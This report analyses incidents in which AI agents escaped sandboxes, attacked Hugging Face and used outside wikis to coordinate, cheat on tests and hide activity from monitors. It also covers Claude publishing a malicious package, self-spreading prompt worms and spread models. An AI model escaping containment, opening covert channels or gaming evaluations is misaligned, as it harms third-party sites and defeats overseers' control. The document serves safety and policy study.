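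Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no sanctions and no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Agents gave 1,084 downvotes to 6.7 million comments. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and about 3.2 million upvotes, so downvotes made up 0.6 percent of votes on posts, compared with 10 to 20 percent on Reddit. Ten accounts produced a fifth of the content that the researchers labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious, and together they received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

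Both studies found little open hostility, but they interpret this differently. Zerhoudi and colleagues found open harassment in only 3.1 percent of posts and comments. Manik and Wang infer regulation from the lack of toxic replies, but the replies might be polite simply because developers train models to be agreeable. To show regulation, researchers would need to find that agents that break a norm get different responses from those that don't.

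Downvotes are an imperfect measure of that response. If agents mostly follow their checklists, and no step tells them to downvote, the lack of downvotes is weak evidence of what they would object to. Agents might also correct each other in words. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for this with a program that classifies how a comment relates to the post above it, and found conflict in 0.01 percent of cases. The program was trained on human debates, so it could easily miss a mild warning such as "check this script before you run it". Feng and colleagues, however, concluded that agents enforce local norms.

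Based on these studies, platforms have little reason to leave enforcement to current agents. A warning in the comments might help later readers, but it would seldom reach the post's author, since 91.4 percent of authors never commented in their own threads.

A platform could instead add a checklist step that tells agents to report any post asking for passwords or keys. Nobody seems to have tested this on Moltbook. Agents might well comply, but the platform would then have to deal with false reports, and an operator with eighty-eight accounts could use all of them to report an honest post.

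### DseWiki

Moltbook has some means of controlling its agents: registered accounts, access keys and a checklist that the agents fetch. The operators of a host site have no such means of controlling the agents that use it, and may not know the agents are there.

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers, about 25 years old and almost dormant. Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that it had received about ten edits in twenty years, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about twenty in the last ten. On 11 May 2026, agents began to fill it with pages. By mid-June they were using it to leave each other answers to timed questions of the kind AI companies use to test their models.

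Independent researchers from the Nightingale Collective discovered the pages in late August. They counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, according to *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September). Some of the messages contained ways to cheat on the tasks or to hide what the agents were doing. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site. A security specialist at King's College London called this attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

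The wiki's volunteer administrator thought the pages were spam and began deleting them in June. For five days the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, so the wiki grew by about 1,500 pages. The agents noticed the deletions but kept creating pages. They also replaced the wiki's front page with their own collection of links.

The volunteer could tell that these pages didn't belong without knowing anyone's intent, but deleting them by hand was four times too slow. The site got one or two edits a year, so a server limit of ten new pages a day would have blocked more than 97 percent of the agents' pages without bothering any human user. But somebody would have had to set the limit in advance, and few people expect thousands of visitors on a site that has barely been used for years.

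The agents used the wiki for roughly two months. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that their activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers infer that employees found out and shut the agents down. If so, the operator was able to stop the activity at once, after the wiki's host had failed to stop it by deleting pages.

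### What OpenAI has confirmed

The researchers had several reasons to think the agents were OpenAI's. About half of the accounts had names that suggested the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". According to server logs, much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly afterwards. The visits are probably the strongest evidence, because anyone can choose an account name or rent space on Azure.

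OpenAI at first declined to comment on a report it hadn't seen. A day after the report came out, it acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. It called the episode the "wiki incident" and treated it as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions. It didn't say what it had known or when. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied a separate claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

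OpenAI also hasn't publicly explained why its agents used the wiki. Satter and Seetharaman report in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the researchers who found the pages think the company had given the agents research questions and allowed them to read the web but not post on it. If they are right, the agents used DseWiki without OpenAI's permission, as well as misusing the site.

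Regulators have had little more information than the public. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' notes fits neither category well. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that one of the company's footnotes mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, together with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months.

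### The other sites

Within hours of the first report, volunteers were finding similar messages elsewhere by searching for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents had used on DseWiki. By 9 September, everyone who spoke to Reuters agreed that there were more than ten further sites. One researcher counted 18, and the group that found DseWiki counted 23. Reuters couldn't verify each claim. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that most of the finds were small and that volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. It told Reuters that a broader review was under way and that it had found nothing else on the scale of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

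The sites were mostly small and old. They included wikis about puzzle games, a hobbyist site about text-editing software, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that a high school teacher's chemistry wiki received close to 30 edits between May and July.

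Site limits would be less effective on the chemistry wiki than on DseWiki, because thirty edits in about two months would fall under any cap that still let a class use the site. When agents spread their messages over twenty sites, each host sees only a little odd activity and none can see the whole exchange. The owner of a small site could require a login or turn off editing, but either would also hinder the students.

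Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said on 9 September that OpenAI hadn't contacted him. He put the responsibility on "the people and organizations behind it", not on the machine.

Wikipedia, a large site with clear rules and its own security staff, did better, but its rules didn't keep the agents out. It allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the volunteer community approves. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes edits that the foundation, which runs Wikipedia, believes came from OpenAI's agents. Nobody had asked for approval. Almost all of the edits were tests in areas that ordinary readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool in ways that the foundation considers potentially malicious. The foundation found no sign that agents had used its sites to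 coordinate or had compromised its systems. Its defences may have worked, or the agents may have found easier places to leave messages.

Those agents made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of the Wikimedia Foundation's services in May, and staff had to work out afterwards who was responsible. The foundation wants AI companies to at least make their systems easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them. Unless they do, the foundation can apply its approval rule only to bots whose operators come forward or whose edits reveal that they are automated.

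## Whether isolation holds, and what it costs

If the company running AI agents can confine them to their sandboxes, website owners don't have to block them. OpenAI was trying to confine its agents in July 2026, when agents in separate sandboxes found one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It switched off its usual safeguards against hacking so that the test would show what the models could do. To contain the agents, it relied on sandboxes without direct internet access.

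The agents shared an internal service for downloading software. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

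Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scoring worked. They were trying to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, so the attack gained them nothing.

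Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents did things that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. They also shared what they learned about getting out, so a gap in the isolation between sandboxes weakened the other barriers too.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

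| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert still didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert, which staff traced to agents exchanging messages during a test | Staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the shared service and gained control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
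| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving credentials | Staff began stopping the tests |

Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new board. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The alert three days later concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the company announced its role the next day.

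The outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI and couldn't query the research model that did most of the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though the investigators say they marked any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

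OpenAI also set the scope, which mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded how well its safeguards had worked. The public explanation of why the isolation failed is therefore largely OpenAI's own. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

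Besides removing shared services, OpenAI now monitors the chains of thought of its stronger models whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under that rule, they might have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company assessed this already knowing what had happened, which favours a good result.

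### What failed in the other cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

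Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Each run involved a single agent that did not try to contact others, so these cases show that agents were not kept separate from outside systems but provide no evidence about keeping them separate from each other.

OpenAI's network block was incomplete in the incident of 20 September. A configuration error let a research model gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The DseWiki agents may have found a similar gap, if OpenAI had meant them to read the web but not post to it.

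An operator can find an open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox. If the block is incomplete, that attempt may fail while another route still works, so the operator has to test other routes too. Both tests can fail to reveal a shared service, so the operator also has to check everything both agents can use.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, but doesn't give the cause. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May with information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some were sandbox escapes, but others were fabricated results, which isolation wouldn't prevent.

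### Why there is no failure rate

Calculating how often isolation fails would require knowing how many environments operators meant to isolate and how many of those had a way out. Nobody has published both numbers.

Anthropic has come closest to measuring how often isolation fails. It widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else of similar severity. These figures don't give a failure rate for isolation, because the search covered training, many kinds of evaluation and logs from subagents, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of these runs were supposed to be sealed. The search also counted cases of serious harm, so its count leaves out holes in a sandbox that no agent used, or that an agent used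 harmlessly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in recent evaluations inside its own sandboxes, no model broke through the boundary to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. Models did exploit various misconfigurations, though none of this compromised outside systems. Anthropic doesn't say how many misconfigurations there were.

The July incident doesn't show how often isolation fails either. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6 percent of them. But one agent set up the board and others found it, so these weren't 1,200 separate failures. Isolation also didn't necessarily work for the remaining agents, since some may never have looked for a way out.

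### When "that wasn't isolation" is a fair reply

People who favour isolation can reply that nobody had properly isolated these agents, so the incidents show only that operators made mistakes. Anthropic similarly believes its own cases would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as it intended.

That is a fair reply to Anthropic's incidents, because the missing condition was simple and somebody could have checked it before the test. The claim would be wrong if an agent reached the internet from an environment that had passed the check. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

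In the July incident, the reply holds for only one of the two barriers. The agents were never isolated from each other by Goguen and Meseguer's definition, because one agent could use the shared service to change what another saw. OpenAI could have known this in advance from the design alone. But the agents also got through the barrier OpenAI had put between them and the internet, using flaws that OpenAI didn't know about.

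An operator has to say before a run what counts as isolated and how to test for it. Otherwise, a defender of isolation could answer any escape by saying that software with an undiscovered flaw doesn't isolate anything, and no escape could count as evidence that isolation fails. Nobody can check for flaws that nobody has discovered, so on this view an operator may learn that an environment wasn't isolated only when an agent gets out. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement about the incident, still called the environment "highly isolated". Anyone who would have accepted that description on 1 July can't fairly reject it just because the agents got out.

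Some incidents don't test isolation because the agent was allowed access from the start. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Even where the reply is fair, it has limited value to someone deciding whether to rely on isolation, because it covers only isolation used perfectly. Contraceptive researchers report one failure rate for perfect use and another for typical use, which includes people's mistakes. Someone choosing a policy needs to know how isolation performs in typical use. The same applies to platform rules, whose defenders could say that Moltbook's comment limit would have worked if the server had enforced it.

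OpenAI's experience since July is some evidence of how well isolation holds in typical use at a company with plenty of money and strong reasons to get it right. It spent part of August strengthening its research environment, but the September incident still happened. During the pause that followed, the agents OpenAI uses to test its defences escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

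OpenAI says it has since fixed these weaknesses, and that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. In October, METR and Redwood reported further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

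Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. Her objection applies more strongly to barriers that depend on flawless software than to removing a connection altogether, since a more capable agent can find more bugs in a package store but can't use a store it has no connection to. Some connection usually remains, though. Even Anthropic's strict default for cyber evaluations lets the sandbox connect to the model.

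How often agents test a barrier also matters. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

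These results suggest that ordinary deployed agents would attack their sandboxes less often than the summer's incidents imply. They also make it hard to blame the incidents on isolation alone. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It has since withdrawn part of that judgement, because Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

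### What isolation costs

An isolated agent can't use anything its operator didn't put inside the barrier. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach and left the first known note asking other agents for it. Blocking the network made these tasks impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for a way around the block.

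An operator can reduce that pressure by putting the necessary files in the sandbox, or by making it acceptable for the agent to stop and report that it can't finish. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report in these cases. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution.

Agents without outside access can't do work that needs the live web, and agents kept fully apart can't delegate work to one another, which OpenAI trains its frontier models to do. With a boundary around the whole group, agents could still delegate but couldn't reach current web pages. Isolation also makes testing less realistic. Anthropic allows evaluations that need the internet, but for unreleased models it first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

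Neither company has quantified how much isolation reduces its agents' usefulness. OpenAI said in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported significant costs and delays to frontier research. A company could measure the loss by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without network access, much as Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL.

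The clearest costs so far are pauses, most of which have ended:

| Company | What stopped | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, from 25 July | No restart reported |
| OpenAI | Training by reward of its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Ended in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Restarted on 28 August |
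| OpenAI | Training by reward and internal use of its frontier models, from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, from 23 July | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August; some still awaited review or better monitoring |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports the pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the restart date as 28 August. In August, many workloads for OpenAI's Astra model were also waiting to move to stricter environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the restrictions had delayed some of that work too. Stopping cyber evaluations has a similar drawback, because companies use them to determine which safeguards a model needs before release.

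These pauses show the disruption caused by repairing isolation more than by maintaining it, and isolation wasn't the only reason for them. OpenAI paused in August partly because of Astra's expected hacking ability. Its training has resumed offline, so a leading laboratory can evidently train models without internet access, though perhaps more slowly. A laboratory can often supply the files a training task needs in advance, but this won't work for an agent meant to learn from other agents' future posts on Moltbook.

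## Whether controls on single agents stop harm from spreading through a network

An operator can't isolate an agent that has to learn from other agents' posts, so the operator has to protect it by filtering what it reads and limiting what it can do. Researchers usually test such controls on one agent or a small team. An agent that ignored 96 percent of malicious posts would do well in such a test, but if fifty such agents read each post, two on average will act on it. If both repost it, the number of new cases can double every round.

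### A model of spread

Suppose an agent acts on a malicious post and publishes a copy of it. If k other agents read the copy, and a share p of them act on it and publish copies of their own, each case causes on average

R = k × p

new cases. After n rounds, a single case leads to about Rⁿ new ones in the latest round. The harm grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

The figures in this example are invented. If k is 50 and p is 4 percent, R is 2, and the tenth round brings 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, new cases. With one round per 30-minute heartbeat, that takes five hours, so an outbreak that began at midnight would reach this size before most operators were awake. A filter that removes 60 percent of copies before any agent reads them lowers k to 20. Permission limits might halve p, for example by stopping half the agents that would otherwise run the command in the post.

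| Controls | k | p | R | New cases in round ten | All cases by then, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4% | 2 | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| Filter | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Permission limits | 50 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Both | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | almost none | 1.7 |

A filter that blocks 60 percent of malicious posts is almost useless to an operator whose agent holds bank passwords, but it still stops an outbreak in which each infected agent would otherwise infect two others on average. To stop an outbreak, a filter has to block more than 1 − 1/R of the malicious posts, where R is the average number of agents each infected agent would infect without the filter. That threshold is half if R is 2 and three quarters if R is 4.

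But keeping R below 1 does little against an attacker who publishes many copies himself. With the filter in place, 1,000 copies would still affect about 800 agents directly and another 3,200 through reposts.

Operators who limit their own agents also protect other people's. If half of all agents could never act on a harmful post, R (the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect) would fall from 2 to 1, even though the other half were as easy to fool as before.

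Isolation lowers k, the number of agents that can read each copy. In a closed group of forty agents, at most 39 others can read a copy, so R can still reach 1.56 and the post can spread through much of the group, but not beyond it. To stop it from spreading inside the group, the operator would have to let fewer than 25 agents read each post.

### Removing posts after publication

A moderator who took five minutes to remove each bad post on Moltbook would usually act after the first reader had seen it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds and that 80.6 percent of first comments arrived within five minutes.

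The 55-second figure leaves out the 59.6 percent of posts that received no comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues also attribute the fastest comments to automated responders, and a script that comments on everything won't necessarily run a command it finds in a post.

How many readers a post gets later depends on the feed. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed Moltbook from its launch to 6 October and found that the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post gets comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Suppose reading follows the same curve from the first minute to the end of the first day, which is a guess because they measured in half-hour steps. About 56 percent of the day's readers would then come in the first hour, so removing every copy an hour after publication would lower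 R only from 2 to 1.13. To bring R down to 1, moderators would have to remove each copy within about 38 minutes.

In Moltbook's early weeks, spam filled the largest community so fast that a new post stayed visible for only five to ten minutes, according to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Removing a post after half an hour would have made almost no difference, because most of its readers would already have seen it.

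### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes even mixing, meaning every copy reaches about the same number of agents and all agents are equally likely to read it. But attention on Moltbook is very uneven. In data from De Marzo and colleagues, the 0.49 percent of posts with at least 100 comments received about 62 percent of all comments.

If one copy in a hundred reaches 5,000 agents and the other ninety-nine reach none, the average is still 50 and R is still 2, but 99 outbreaks in 100 end with the first copy. The remaining one affects 200 agents at once. A platform could therefore recheck posts before they enter a popular feed, which would cover much of what agents read with few checks. Moltbook's "Hot" feed would be a good place to start, since Zenity Labs found posts that had stayed near the top of it for more than 17 days.

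The formula also gives every agent the same p. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested texts containing instructions to pass them on, and found large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that a weakness in one model affects every agent built on it. An outbreak could therefore spread through all the agents on one model and hardly affect the rest, which an average p would hide.

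An outbreak also slows as it runs out of unaffected agents. De Marzo and colleagues counted nearly 124,000 active agents a week during Moltbook's launch, and the number has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. At that size, an outbreak that doubled every round would run short of new agents after about a dozen rounds.

### Zenity Labs' field test

Zenity Labs tested whether posts alone could get agents on Moltbook to act. Its researchers published posts linking to their own harmless web page, which recorded visitors' internet addresses. In less than a week, the page logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries.

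Before the full campaign, the researchers tested draft posts on their own agents, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, by inserting each draft into a saved copy of the feed. The agents mostly ignored obvious prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded more to posts that told a story, ended with an open question or discussed how agents are set up. A filter trained to recognise injected commands would therefore have caught mainly the least effective posts.

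Moltbook slowed the researchers down by limiting how often each account could post and suspending an account that reused the same text. In response, the researchers ran several accounts and varied what they wrote. They also upvoted their own posts, supplying 14 of the 35 upvotes on one post.

The test doesn't give a value for p, because the researchers couldn't see how many agents read the posts without following the link. The number of addresses also may not match the number of agents, since several agents can share one address and one agent can use several. Following a link is a small step that many operators would allow, and the agents might have been more careful about running a command or handing over a password.

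The visits don't measure R either, because the researchers kept publishing posts themselves. They saw other agents publish variations on their posts, which is at least one step of copying, but they give examples and no count. An attacker who can reach a thousand agents directly may not need a post that spreads. The best defence here was probably a permission limit, because an agent that can open only a fixed list of addresses can't visit an unknown page, however interesting the post is.

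### False claims that stay in memory

An agent can also spread a false claim without following any instruction, by treating it as true and repeating it. In the heartbeat experiments of Zhang and colleagues, false posts misled agents in up to 61 percent of cases. These experiments cover only part of p because they measured what agents did for their operators, not whether the agents reposted the claims.

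Within a session, apparent consensus had the strongest influence on agents, who were more likely to accept a claim if others seemed to agree with it. If the same happens on a real network, p rises as copies accumulate, and an outbreak could speed up as it grows. A few coordinated accounts could also fake consensus from the start.

Zhang and colleagues then made the test more realistic by scattering the false posts among ordinary ones and letting OpenClaw trim its context as usual. Some of the false claims still carried over into later sessions. By then an agent may have lost the record of where a claim came from, so it can present a stranger's post as its own knowledge.

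Memory also makes an outbreak harder to end, because an agent may repeat a stored claim days after the platform removed the original post. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a large share of agents carry a self-spreading text, operators may have to reset most of them at once, or the text will spread again from any that were not reset.

### Self-spreading prompts

Researchers built the first self-spreading prompts for language models in 2024. Morris II was a prompt hidden in an email. When an AI assistant processed the email, it leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next assistant. Prompt Infection passed instructions between agents in one system, and Agent Smith spread an image through a simulated population of agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that Morris II and Prompt Infection were limited to specific applications and didn't persist between sessions.

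The second limit no longer holds for agents with long-term memory. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies the same formula to attacks on these agents, assuming even mixing and five contacts per agent (k = 5). The attack succeeded 40 percent of the time against the most resistant model and 84 percent against a very compliant one, giving R values of 2.0 and 4.2. The outbreak in the compliant model would be hard to stop by lowering k alone, because each agent would have to reach fewer than 1.2 others.

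A prompt can spread between assistants that never contact each other. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), people exchanged documents and asked their own assistants to read and write them. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, a planted prompt reached 60 to 80 percent of the assistants, through chains of up to eight hand-offs. This version of the attack depended on an outside server, so strict limits on outgoing connections would have stopped it. Without the server, the prompt lost detail each time an assistant summarised or rewrote it.

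Papadopoulos and colleagues found a much simpler defence, which was to add a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions. In their experiments, agents exchanged messages in pairs. When an agent carried the self-spreading text in its standing instructions, the text infected the next agent in 55 percent of meetings, which is enough for spread if each agent meets two others. The warning stopped almost all of this spread. The researchers then tried to get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5 with more than 150 new texts, and none spread beyond the first agent it reached. Some warned agents persuaded affected ones to delete the text. This is good evidence that a control on single agents can stop an outbreak, although the researchers tried to defeat the warning on only one model, and a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

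Malicious text also spreads less easily through posts than through direct messages. The researchers' methods failed on a local copy of Moltbook, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the text. The researchers achieved moderate spread on one model only by combining the text with conventional malware, which permission limits on running scripts could have blocked. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions another study in which a text planted through social posts never got past the first step.

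These demonstrations all took place in test environments. To find out whether anything similar had happened outside them, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 1.4 million Moltbook posts published up to 18 March. After setting aside one large spam campaign, they used keywords and a language model to find about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that tried to get agents to pass something on. They concluded that probably none had spread from agent to agent.

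The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in one community and add the same invitation to everything they wrote. Seven accounts posting in sync, probably run by one person, produced most of the activity. A few other agents complied, but they stopped when the seven accounts did.

The closest thing to an exception was Crustafarianism, a religion for agents, which stayed active slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. But fewer than ten posts by other agents included its installation command, and some of its followers may have been people who had read about it elsewhere. The search relied on explicit language about passing things on, so it could have missed subtler texts. It also didn't cover email, other platforms or anything after mid-March.

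Moods don't seem to spread much on Moltbook either. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts attract more replies, but that most of these replies are neutral and there is little sign of negativity carrying over from day to day. This is only weak evidence about whether harmful actions spread, because an agent can follow a post's instructions without copying its tone.

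### Agents that copy or cooperate of their own accord

During OpenAI's July test, agents read one another's notes because the notes helped with tasks they were stuck on. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and this could happen without any note containing an injected command. A filter for such commands would not flag a true and useful sentence like "the package store accepts uploads".

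Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguish inventing an unsafe strategy from adopting another agent's. They tested four model configurations on twenty scenarios. On normal tasks, agents took the prohibited action 0 to 5 percent of the time. When agents continued work in which another agent had already chosen the unsafe course, the rate rose to between 40 and 95 percent, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful action directly.

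A company that tests its agents one at a time on normal tasks would see only the low figure. To use another made-up figure, suppose an agent invents an unsafe shortcut in one of every 10,000 runs. Then 20,000 runs would produce about two cases. Training that made these cases ten times rarer would often prevent the first one, but it wouldn't change R after a case occurred, because R depends on how readily the other agents adopt the idea.

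The high figure probably overstates how persuasive a message from another agent would be. The researchers inserted the unsafe work as if it were the agent's own earlier activity and generated it with a modified model. Wu and colleagues also didn't observe a chain of agents affecting one another. They recommend training agents to reject unsafe plans they receive and abandon those they have begun, as well as closing unintended communication paths. In one public tool for testing coding agents, they found that two containers could exchange data under the default settings. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network stopped this.

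The spread model may not describe the July incident very well. Wu and colleagues point out that agents could have converged on one message board because they learned of it from each other, started with the same information, or discovered it independently. Agents running the same model on similar tasks may well have similar ideas. If hundreds of them find the same board on their own, a low R won't keep them from meeting there.

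Permission limits and isolation still apply to agents that cooperate willingly. An agent that can't connect to Hugging Face can't attack it, whoever suggested the idea. But agents that share notes can also share ways around their limits, as they did in July. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past its own limits. Each would look very safe when tested alone. Among 1,000 such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and all the others can then read how it was done. Dividing them into 25 isolated groups of 40 would leave that chance unchanged but limit the spread of each discovery to 40 agents.

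## Who can impose rules or isolation on agents that others run

Only someone with power over all the agents can divide them into groups of forty. OpenAI had that power in July because it ran every agent in the test, supplied the models and controlled the network. On Moltbook, different people and companies control the agents, the models and the network.

### One agent and four parties

Suppose Jana, who lives in Germany, runs OpenClaw on her home computer. Her agent uses a model that a Californian company runs on its own servers, and it posts on Moltbook, which belongs to Meta. The agent reads a post recommending the calendar skill that steals passwords. It installs the skill, finds that the calendar works and recommends the skill in its own post. Tom's agent reads that post and installs the skill too.

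Moltbook can remove both posts and suspend the accounts. It could also keep agents apart on its site by showing each one only its own group's posts. But it can't control what Jana's agent does on her computer and can only put advice in the instruction file. It also applies its rules unevenly. Its public limit is one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day, but Exame found three accounts posting about every three minutes, one of them averaging 410 posts a day. These accounts may have had special permission. If not, Moltbook could achieve a lot by enforcing the limit on a few accounts, since ten accounts wrote 52 percent of the posts Exame sampled from June to September.

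Jana can impose isolation and permission limits only on her own agent. The OpenClaw Foundation chooses the agent's default settings, which matter because more than 260,000 GitHub users had starred the project by March, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. But the software is open source, so Jana can remove any limit the foundation adds.

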